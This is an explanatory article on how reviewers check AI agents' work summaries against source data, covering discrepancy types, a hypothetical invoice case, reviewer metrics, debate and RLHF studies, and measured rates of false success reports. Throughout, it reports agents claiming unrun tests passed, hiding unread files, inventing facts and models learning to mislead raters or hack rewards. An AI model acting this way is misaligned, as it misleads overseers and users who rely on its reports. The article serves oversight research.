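# Showing reviewers the source data behind an AI agent's summary

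## What a reviewer checks when an AI agent reports its work

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. It reads files, runs commands, calls other programs and changes records, then writes a short summary of what it found and did. The person responsible for the work often sees only this agent summary. Showing reviewers the source data means giving them the original documents, measurements, files or logs that the agent based its summary on.

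Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and talked most about reviewing the work afterward. During that review, many skimmed the agent's own explanations and change summaries, or assumed its plan accurately described the work. Such trust is sometimes misplaced. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 agent reports they examined.

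### Approvers, raters and auditors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when they see a risk that calls for it. People do this from different positions, and the harm a wrong summary does depends on the position.

An approver decides on one case before anything happens, such as whether to make a payment or merge code. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight, and their example is a radiologist who corrects one patient's AI-generated report. If the approver misses an error, one bad decision goes through.

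An auditor reads records afterwards, usually across many cases, and a mistake at this stage leaves a faulty pattern in place. The work overlaps with what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, where a designer might notice over many tasks that a model's performance has drifted, and with compliance oversight, where an officer enforces rules and contracts.

That scheme has no exact counterpart to raters. A rater scores an agent's output, and developers use the scores to compare models or train them. A rater who believes a false summary therefore rewards the agent for writing it. Automated raters can make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulates software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its scores from an automated judge rose without any gain in accuracy.

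### An invoice and six kinds of discrepancy

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an agent to prepare payments to suppliers. For one payment, the agent has three files: an invoice for $12,400, a purchase order for $10,400, and a carrier's notice that the goods have left the supplier's warehouse. The agent writes "invoice matches the order, delivery confirmed" and recommends payment. A clerk must review the recommendation and approve or reject the payment. If she approves it, the company pays $2,000 more than the order allows for goods that may not have arrived.

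A discrepancy is any difference between a summary and its source data that could change a decision. The agent's sentence contains two of the six discrepancies in the table, and small changes to its wording produce the other four.

| Kind of discrepancy | What the agent writes | What the files and the log contain |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The buyer agreed to a $2,000 surcharge." | No mention of a surcharge anywhere |
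| Distorted fact | "Invoice matches the order." | Totals of $12,400 and $10,400 |
| Omission | "Invoice and order are both on file. Pay." | Both documents, with totals $2,000 apart |
| Conclusion the data do not bear out | "Delivery confirmed." | A notice of dispatch, no receipt |
| Citation to the wrong document | "Order total: $12,400," with a link | Behind the link, an older order from the same supplier |
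| Reported action that never took place | "I checked with the warehouse." | No message to the warehouse |

Errors similar to most of these occur in real agent work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an invented fact. An agent reported that a slimmed-down neural network used about 596 picojoules of energy, but its own results file listed 1,191.4 for both that network and the full-sized one. The agent had halved the number in its write-up, based on an assumption it never tested. Yang and colleagues describe a distorted fact, in which an agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 when the directory held 10.

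Yang and colleagues also describe an agent that ran a code checker, kept only the output line saying that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and announced "All clean." The checker can print that line even when it has found errors, so the line didn't support the agent's conclusion. Another agent declared a new version of a service "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version, which is the same kind of mistake as linking to the older order.

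Perhaps the plainest kind of false report describes an action that never happened. In a case from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it had run no tests and had only read and searched files. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) catalogued such failures from Reddit posts in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They paraphrase a user who found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported otherwise.

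An omission is harder to find than the others because there is no false sentence to check. In the invoice case, both documents are on file, so a clerk who confirms each line of the summary will approve the payment. She finds the $2,000 gap only if she starts from the documents and looks for what the agent left out. Yang and colleagues warn that raters who score only for the absence of false claims also favor omission, since an agent can avoid error by withdrawing a whole claim, including the part that was true.

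The kinds also require different evidence. The clerk can find the false match by checking the purchase order, but needs a record of the agent's actions to check whether it contacted the warehouse, because no invoice or order can show that.

### Linking a claim to its evidence

A claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own. "Invoice matches the order, delivery confirmed" contains two claims. The files contradict the first and don't establish the second, though the goods may well have arrived. Yang and colleagues code contradicted and unsupported claims separately, and note that a lack of support does not by itself make a claim false.

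Several terms describe how a claim is connected to its evidence. A trace is the step-by-step record of an agent's messages, its tool calls (requests to other programs) and their results. Provenance is the record of which data, steps and actors produced a result. Attribution is the link from a claim to the source the agent gives as support for it, and a citation is the visible form of that link. A source supports a claim if a reader of the source would accept that it states or implies the claim.

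A claim can have attribution, provenance or support without having all three. If an agent reports "order total: $12,400" for this year's order but links to last year's, the claim has attribution, but the linked page doesn't support it, even though it shows the right number. An agent may also open the correct order, so the provenance is correct, but copy the total wrongly. And a correct claim with no citation may be fully supported by a file the reader has to find herself.

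Judging whether a source supports a statement takes more than matching words, because the reviewer has to know what the statement means. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defines when a statement is "attributable to identified sources". It starts with statements that are complete propositions on their own, then extends the definition to statements whose meaning depends on context. "Delivery confirmed" depends on context, so before the clerk can check it against a source, she has to fill in which goods were delivered, where, and who confirmed it. If the full statement is "the company's warehouse has confirmed that it received the goods on this order", a dispatch notice clearly doesn't support it.

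In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) describe a reviewer who starts from a claim and asks what supports it, which file contains the evidence, which action produced or changed that file, and whether any check validated it. A complete trace may contain every answer and still be hard to use, because the reviewer must work out which of its many entries bear on the claim. Kim and colleagues describe this as a difference between visibility and auditability.

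### Whether the summary matches its source, and whether the source is true

Suppose the buyer and the supplier agreed on $12,400, but someone in purchasing typed $10,400 into the order by mistake. An agent that writes "the invoice exceeds the order by $2,000" has reported its source data correctly, but the order is wrong and the supplier is owed the full $12,400. Conversely, if the goods reached the warehouse an hour ago, "delivery confirmed" may be true even though nothing the agent read supports it.

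Access to the source data lets the clerk check whether the agent's report matches it, but she has to ask purchasing whether the order itself is correct. Research papers sometimes blur this distinction with words like "accuracy" and "veracity". Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), whose participants checked AI-generated answers against articles, explicitly define veracity as accuracy relative to the source text, so a participant could score perfectly on an article full of mistakes.

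A reviewer also checks whether the agent did its job well, which Yang and colleagues separate from whether it reported honestly. An agent can give an accurate report of a task it didn't finish. It can also finish a task and describe it wrongly, as when the agent with the miscounted task list created the four new files it was supposed to create but reported the wrong total. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators score the work and the report separately. A single score is hard to give when an agent writes "the totals differ by $2,000, so I have not recommended payment", because no payment went out but the summary is exactly what the clerk needed.

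### Scoring the reviewer

Given a definition of a wrong output, each review has one of four outcomes. Suppose the agent makes 100 payment recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and the clerk decides as follows.

| | Recommendation right (90) | Recommendation wrong (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk accepts | 80 correct acceptances | 2 missed errors |
| Clerk rejects | 10 false rejections | 8 caught errors |

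Her catch rate, the share of wrong outputs she rejects, is 8 of 10, or 80%. Her false rejection rate, the share of right outputs she rejects, is 10 of 90, or about 11%. Her overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 88 of 100.

Now take a colleague who approves everything unread. He accepts all 90 correct recommendations and all 10 wrong ones, so his accuracy is 90%, better than hers, with a catch rate of zero. The general relation is

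accuracy = (1 − p)(1 − F) + pC,

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, F the false rejection rate and C the catch rate. When errors are rare, C hardly matters to the total. With one wrong output in a hundred, going from catching nothing to catching everything raises accuracy by a single percentage point. An accuracy figure can thus hide the one thing a reviewer is there to do.

This is more than a textbook worry. Irons and colleagues had 162 online participants judge AI-generated answers, about 30% of them wrong. One group had the full article to check against, another had three retrieved passages, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. Overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The groups accepted very different shares of the answers, though: 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%. Accuracy, acceptance and the share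 of wrong answers are enough to recover the catch rate, since

C = (accuracy − acceptance + p) / 2p.

The catch rate is therefore roughly 74% with the article, 81% with the passages and 41% with the explanation. These are estimates from group averages, but they agree with the study's direct comparison, in which the group with explanations did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the others.

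A catch rate alone can also mislead, because a clerk who rejects every recommendation catches every error. Researchers often address this with signal detection, a method that separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily she gives one answer or the other. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" means accepting correct AI advice and a "false alarm" means accepting wrong advice, so the catch rate is one minus the false alarm rate. Both rates there cover only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, so they are hard to compare with figures that cover every case.

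### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is the act of accepting a wrong AI output that the reviewer would have rejected after checking it or using their own judgment. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other information, can lead to overreliance. Irons and colleagues also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior, and point out that people can make the opposite mistake of rejecting outputs that would have helped them.

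The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats automation bias as a threat to oversight itself. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs off on it. One of its examples is a British police force whose officers made the final custody decisions but frequently followed an algorithm's risk score. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of the same tendency among the developers they studied, especially when the work was unfamiliar. One developer, faced with a software library he had never used, said, "I usually will have to trust the model."

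However, a missed error is not always overreliance. If the clerk has the invoice and the order on her screen and approves the payment without looking at them, she is overrelying on the agent. But if she has only the sentence "invoice matches the order, delivery confirmed", cannot open either document, and has no reason to doubt the sentence, she has nothing to check. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so, and her approval would be a small example.

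## Why a report without its evidence is hard to check

An agent's report is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the agent would have reported something else if the claim were false. If the agent writes "invoice matches the order, delivery confirmed" only when the totals agree, a clerk who sees nothing else can infer that they do. If the agent writes that sentence whether or not they agree, she learns nothing from it.

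### How much a report should change a reviewer's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on this. It takes the odds that a claim is true before the report arrives and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false).

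Suppose, for illustration, that an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks, and that it reports success after 98% of its successes and 80% of its failures. Before the report, the odds of success are 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio for a report of success is 0.98/0.80, or 1.225, so the odds after reading one are about 11 to 1, a probability of 91.7%. The report has raised the reviewer's confidence by less than two percentage points.

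Now suppose she also compares the result with its source data, a check that passes 95% of correct results and 25% of wrong ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, and raises her confidence to 97.7%. Here is the same calculation for 1,000 tasks.

| | Task succeeded | Task failed | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Agent reports success | 882 | 80 | 91.7% |
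| Agent reports success and the check passes | 838 | 20 | 97.7% |

The check rejects 44 correct results, so when a result fails the check there is still a 42% chance that the task succeeded. But it catches 60 of the 80 failures that a reviewer who trusted the reports would have accepted.

The reviewer's confidence depends mostly on how often the agent reports success after it fails. If the agent reported all its successes, instead of 98%, her confidence after a report of success would rise only slightly, to 91.8%. If it reported success after only 10% of its failures, her confidence would be 98.9% before she opened any files. But she can't estimate that rate from the reports alone, because a false report of success looks like a true one. Someone has to compare a sample of reports with their sources.

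The 97.7% figure also assumes independence. Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the check is as likely to catch failures the agent misreported as failures it reported correctly, and if its chance of passing a successful task doesn't depend on what the agent reported. This assumption may be too generous, because an agent is probably most likely to misreport a failure that looks like a success, and the same failure may fool the reviewer. If the check caught only 40% of the misreported failures, 48 of the 80 would pass and her confidence would reach only 94.6%. If she only reread the summary, it would stay at 91.7%.

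### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

When a sender's interests differ from the receiver's, how much she can learn from his message depends on whether she can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot verify, which economists now call cheap talk.

In a simple version of their model, a contractor knows what share of a job he has finished, and every share is equally likely. The client hears his message, estimates the share and pays accordingly. She wants her estimate to be exact, while he wants it to be 10 percentage points too high. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between her estimate and the one they want. Exact reporting can't last, because if the client believed his numbers, he would inflate them, and she would then have reason to discount them.

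At best, the contractor can credibly tell her whether the share is below or above 30%, and she will estimate 15% or 65% accordingly. The cutoff is 30% because a contractor who has finished exactly that much wants her to estimate 40%, which is 25 points from both of her estimates. If he wanted an estimate 25 points or more above the truth, she could learn nothing from his messages. The same problem can arise with an AI agent, even one that doesn't want anything, because training that rewards reports of success can bias its reports in the same direction.

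Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a seller who can withhold information but can't falsify it, for instance because buyers can inspect any document he produces. Sellers with the best goods show their documents. Buyers conclude that the silent sellers have something worse and offer them less, so the best of those sellers now gain by showing theirs. This continues until only the sellers with the worst goods gain nothing by disclosing. A skeptical buyer therefore learns the quality of every product, even though each seller chose what to reveal.

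But Milgrom's buyer can treat a missing document as a warning only if he knows that it exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that when investors can't be sure a manager has any information, he can keep bad news to himself, because his silence might also mean that he knows nothing. The clerk is like Milgrom's buyer if company policy requires an order, an invoice and a warehouse receipt for every payment. If the agent attaches only the first two, she can treat the missing receipt as a warning. A developer reviewing changes across 200 files is more like Dye's investors, since he may not know which test results or logs should be there.

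Even genuine evidence is weaker when the agent selects it. Suppose a working program passes every test, while a broken one passes each test half the time, independently of the others. If the reviewer picks one test in advance and the program passes, the likelihood ratio in favor of a working program is 2. If the agent runs ten tests and shows one that passed, the ratio is almost exactly 1, because a broken program will pass at least one of ten tests 99.9% of the time. The reviewer therefore needs to choose the evidence herself, or at least see everything the agent could have chosen from.

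### Debates in which the judge sees only quotations

Another way to counter selective evidence is to have an opponent point out what the first party left out. Irving and colleagues proposed this for AI systems in 2018 and called it debate. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a human or a weaker model judges. Researchers have often tested the idea by giving the debaters a text that the judge can't read, so the judge is in roughly the same position as the clerk when she has only the agent's account.

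*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first trials of debate with people failed. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long passages. They showed arguments for a right and a wrong answer to people who hadn't read the whole passage. The arguments didn't make those people more accurate, and neither did a second round of counterarguments. But in the single-round study, people did improve when they saw selected excerpts from the passage.

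*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports more success with longer, interactive debates. The debates used QuALITY questions about science fiction stories, so the judges had little prior knowledge to draw on. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software certified as word-for-word. Each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

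The judge decided when to stop. Her score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Additional evidence therefore carried a small penalty, just as it takes up a busy reviewer's time.

The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single expert argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The consultant could also use certified quotations, and had twice the space per turn so that each round had as much text as a debate round. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter and used 61% as much quoted evidence.

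A judge who always believed the consultant would have been right half the time, so judges learned a good deal from quotations and questions even without an opponent. Every session allowed both, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The effect of adding an opponent is clearer, and the judges' mistakes help explain it. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of errors in human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of errors in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 33% of mistakes the judge had ended the session before a debater could respond to her final reasoning. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy.

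*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported stronger results with AI debaters. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The debaters could mark passages as quotations, and a tool labeled each one "verified" only if it exactly matched part of the source text. The experimenters told judges to trust only verified quotations.

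Matching quotations against the source rules out invented wording, but a debater can still quote one sentence and leave out the next one, which reverses the meaning of the first. The judge has to rely on the opponent to notice and quote the missing sentence. Similarly, software that verifies quotations won't detect the omission if the clerk's agent quotes the invoice total accurately but never mentions the order.

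Debate helps a judge less reliably when the debaters have no hidden text to draw on. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate with language models as judges. Debate beat direct answering when only the debaters could read the source text, but gave mixed results on other tasks, such as mathematics and coding. Much of the advantage in the reading tasks may therefore come from the evidence that debaters pass on to the judge.

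Carro and colleagues also used no hidden text. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology for judges who weren't experts. The share of human judges who picked the true statement of two rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterward, a statistically significant gain. A single consultant produced no gain. About half the judges had started with a false belief about the topic, so debate corrected some of them, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

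The researchers also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions that the debaters didn't discuss, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4% with a p-value of 1.0, so chance could easily account for the difference. Among AI judges with no belief assigned in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

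*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that for debate to help AI judges on code and logic tasks, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to verify the critic's statements instead of just summarizing them. In two pairings of models where debate had no effect, the judge verified less once a critic joined in, by tens of percentage points, as criticism took the place of checking. A human reviewer could make the same mistake by relying on a second AI's approval instead of opening the files.

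### Ratings that reward convincing answers

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the first model toward outputs that the second predicts people will like. Michael and colleagues point out that if raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. They designed consultancy as a worst case of this situation.

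Even an imperfect check can make admitting failure score higher than falsely claiming success. Suppose a rater gives 1 point for a success report she approves, 0 for one she rejects, and half a point for an honest admission of failure. If she approves every success report without checking, an agent that has failed gets 1 point for claiming success and half a point for admitting the truth. If she uses the source check from the first example, which passes only 25% of wrong results, the false claim gets 0.25 points on average, less than the half point for admitting the truth.

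Wen and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained models with a standard RLHF procedure on QuALITY reading questions and programming problems, then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

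These evaluators had the passage in front of them when they judged the reading questions, but they had time limits of roughly 3 to 10 minutes. The results therefore show that persuasive answers can mislead people who are checking in a hurry, though a careful reader of the source might still have caught the errors. Møller and Pierri (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, saw a similar weakness in an experiment with about 900 people who could all watch the videos their questions were about. When an AI assistant deliberately gave false answers, accuracy fell by up to 32%.

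In a further test, Wen and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a perfect one, given only when the model's answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model had no incentive to improve its explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. A model can therefore become more accurate without its raters noticing, so approval is a poor measure of progress as well as a poor training target.

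The models in the 2024 experiment are now outdated, but researchers still find the same failure. Carro and colleagues describe work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning to train debaters in front of a weaker AI judge. Accuracy in mathematical reasoning improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. In a more hopeful result from the same review, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training through debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback. Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without doing the task better.

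An older approach helps the rater find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. Readers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than readers who didn't, including flaws that people had planted to mislead. The readers also had the original text, so they could check whether each criticism was fair. The researchers warned that even large models may be able to detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques, so a short list of criticisms doesn't prove that nothing else is wrong.

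More recent work suggests that this simple arrangement may be enough for some tasks. In the code and logic experiments of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate with less computation. Other developers have trained models to cite the passages behind their answers, and Google DeepMind has compared kinds of assistance for human raters.

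### Remembering a source after reading the summary

A reviewer who read the order last week, or attended the meeting that the agent summarized, may think she doesn't need the source on her screen. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested how well people remember an event after a misleading AI summary. They adapted a well-known 1978 experiment on the misinformation effect, in which false information that people receive after an event changes what they later remember of it.

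Participants watched an animated video in which a red car turned at an intersection and hit a pedestrian. The corner had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. A day or two later, participants read a ChatGPT summary that named either the correct sign or the other one. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* adds that they read it one sentence per page, with at least a second on each page, so few could have skimmed it. They then had to identify the sign from their memory of the video.

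The study's main result, quoted in The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026), was that 83.6% of people who had read an accurate summary answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* reports that the analysis included 328 people.

Telling participants that an AI had written the summary gave them no significant protection. ChatGPT wrote all the summaries, but the researchers told some participants that a human transcriber had written theirs. Among people who read the wrong sign, 46.3% of those told the writer was an AI and 43.4% of those told it was a human answered correctly, according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*.

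The same article goes too far in concluding that more than half the misled participants had acquired a false memory. Some people get the road sign wrong without being misled, as 16.4% of those given an accurate summary did. Other misled participants may have remembered nothing about the sign and repeated what they had just read, despite being told to rely on the video. The cause makes little practical difference for a reviewer, who would approve the false claim in either case.

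Misleading summaries had a weaker effect in an earlier experiment. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people who read one recalled slightly more false memories than those in the control and honest conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. A misleading chatbot had a much stronger effect. The size of the effect in the road-sign study, which tested memory of a single detail after a day or two, may therefore not carry over to other material.

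Still, the road-sign figures show how much worse memory could be than the source data as a check. Suppose a reviewer checks the agent's success reports from memory, and her memory matches 83.6% of the true ones and 55.2% of the false ones. Those would be the rates if every wrong answer in the experiment had repeated the sign in the summary. In the example of 1,000 tasks, her confidence in a matching report would rise from 91.7% to about 94.3%, compared with 97.7% if she checked the source data. The summary has influenced her memory, so her memory is not an independent check on it.

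Memory helps even less with omissions. Sim, Eiger and Kohno also had ChatGPT and Gemini write 20 summaries of such videos. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the details the researchers considered central, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car had hit the pedestrian. Someone who had watched the video would probably notice that omission. But a reviewer of an 80-page contract may have read the missing clause once, thought it unimportant and forgotten it, and she will find it again only by going back to the contract.

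## How often agents' reports differ from the record of their work

In 2026, several research groups compared agents' accounts with logs, code or the final state of a system to measure how often agents report success after failing, or a closely related rate. The results range from under 2% to over 80%, largely because the rates have different denominators.

### Claims of success after a failed task

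*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted cases of "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it has not. One set of cases came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. After each run, a program compares the final state of the system with the state the task required. Models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, had produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed.

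The program shows that a run failed, but not what the agent told the customer. Advani therefore sorted the closing messages by typical phrases, such as "successfully" or "I cannot". In about 36% of the failed runs, the agent falsely claimed success, and in 44% it admitted failure or handed the customer to a person. The rest were ambiguous. Human labels matched this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures.

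The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. By setting, it was 45% for the airline, about 47% for the retailer and 3% for the telecom company. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one of the three settings allowed such checks, and it produced only 15 false successes.

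A reviewer can use these figures to estimate how far to trust a report. The airline agents succeeded in 78% of their runs. If they announced every success and falsely claimed success after 45% of failures, a message telling a customer that the change had gone through would be useful evidence, but about 11% of such messages would be false.

Advani found a much higher rate on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents do tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. After each task, the agent writes "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret its prose. Automated tests check what changed in the apps. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%.

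That percentage covers only some of the failures. Advani left out two agent architectures that always wrote "success" when they finished, and 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status. Including the failures among those 3,120 runs would lower the rate. The models, which included GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, were also well behind the state of the art by 2026.

### Detecting false success

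A company could have a second language model read each run and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested this on tau2-bench with five judge models and five prompts, and measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. The judges seem to have relied on tone, because they rated runs with confident closing messages as more complete regardless of the outcome.

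A simple classifier based only on the frequency of words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that each method rated most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. About half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

The classifier, however, learns which wording tends to accompany a false claim in one setting, without verifying the claim itself. Its score fell to about 0.7 or below when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed roughly 20% to 25% of the verdicts of both classifiers and judges. False claims from an agent with a different writing style could therefore go undetected.

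The comparison on AppWorld, where the gap between the two methods is even wider (0.95 against 0.54), is unfair to the judges. All 200 runs in the test set had failed, with the agent falsely claiming success in half and admitting failure in the other half, and Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task. A judge answering "no" with equal confidence each time would have been right about every run and still scored 0.5.

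Newer models can also do better when given a more specific task. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a coding agent's report with the log of its work, using a list of common errors as a guide. It flagged 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct.

### Reviews that skip files

An agent can also do part of a task and report that it did everything. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models for this, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. They gave each agent up to five jobs that required reviewing a collection of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking mathematical proofs. The jobs were feasible, and the files fit within the amount of text each model could process at once. The researchers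 also asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

To determine which files an agent had read, software searched the agent's log for lines of text that appeared in only one file. It counted a file as read if at least one such line had reached the agent. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had and hadn't read.

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything. In 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. The researchers call the first two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, one of three GPT-5.6 models they tested.

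All 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports made a false claim. Grok 4.6 made one in only 8 reports but left the gap unmentioned in another 54. A reviewer who looked only for false statements would have ranked Grok 4.6 as the most honest of the 12 models.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed more, 77%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

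The measure can miss misleading reports. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, and none of those runs counted as misleading even if the report claimed a full reading. But Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the 80.4% figure is a poor estimate for agent work in general.

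### System cards and reports from subagents

Developers now examine this behavior in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's capabilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic.

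A system card's overall risk rating doesn't reliably indicate how accurately a model reports its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. But in the file-review experiment, Sonnet 5 gave a misleading report after 62 of its 75 incomplete reviews.

Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent is an agent that does part of a job for another agent. The user then reads a summary of other summaries, which can contain errors from either stage.

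To test how delegation affects reports, the researchers ran 1,200 more reviews with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half. Agents with subagents covered all the files more often. But when their reviews were incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher than in the runs without subagents.

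That increase doesn't prove that delegation makes an agent less candid. Subagents turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, so the reviews that remained incomplete may differ from those left incomplete without subagents. The experiment also counted a file as read if either the main agent or a subagent had read it, so the rates don't distinguish between a main agent repeating a subagent's false claim and making its own.

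### Reports from developers' own sessions

Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 162 (37%) of 435 agent reports. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions in which developers did their own work rather than benchmark tasks chosen by researchers. One researcher checked each report against the conversation and log that preceded it, and a second verified the result. Of the 162 faulty reports, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The published results for the detection software imply that about a fifth of individual claims were unfaithful, so most were sound.

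Yang and colleagues classified the errors in a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported an observation, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version. A few claims fell into more than one group.

The 69.3% is a share of only the errors that users noticed and agents acknowledged. Users are probably more likely to notice a broken program than a wrong number in a list, so the true share of errors that overstate success may be lower.

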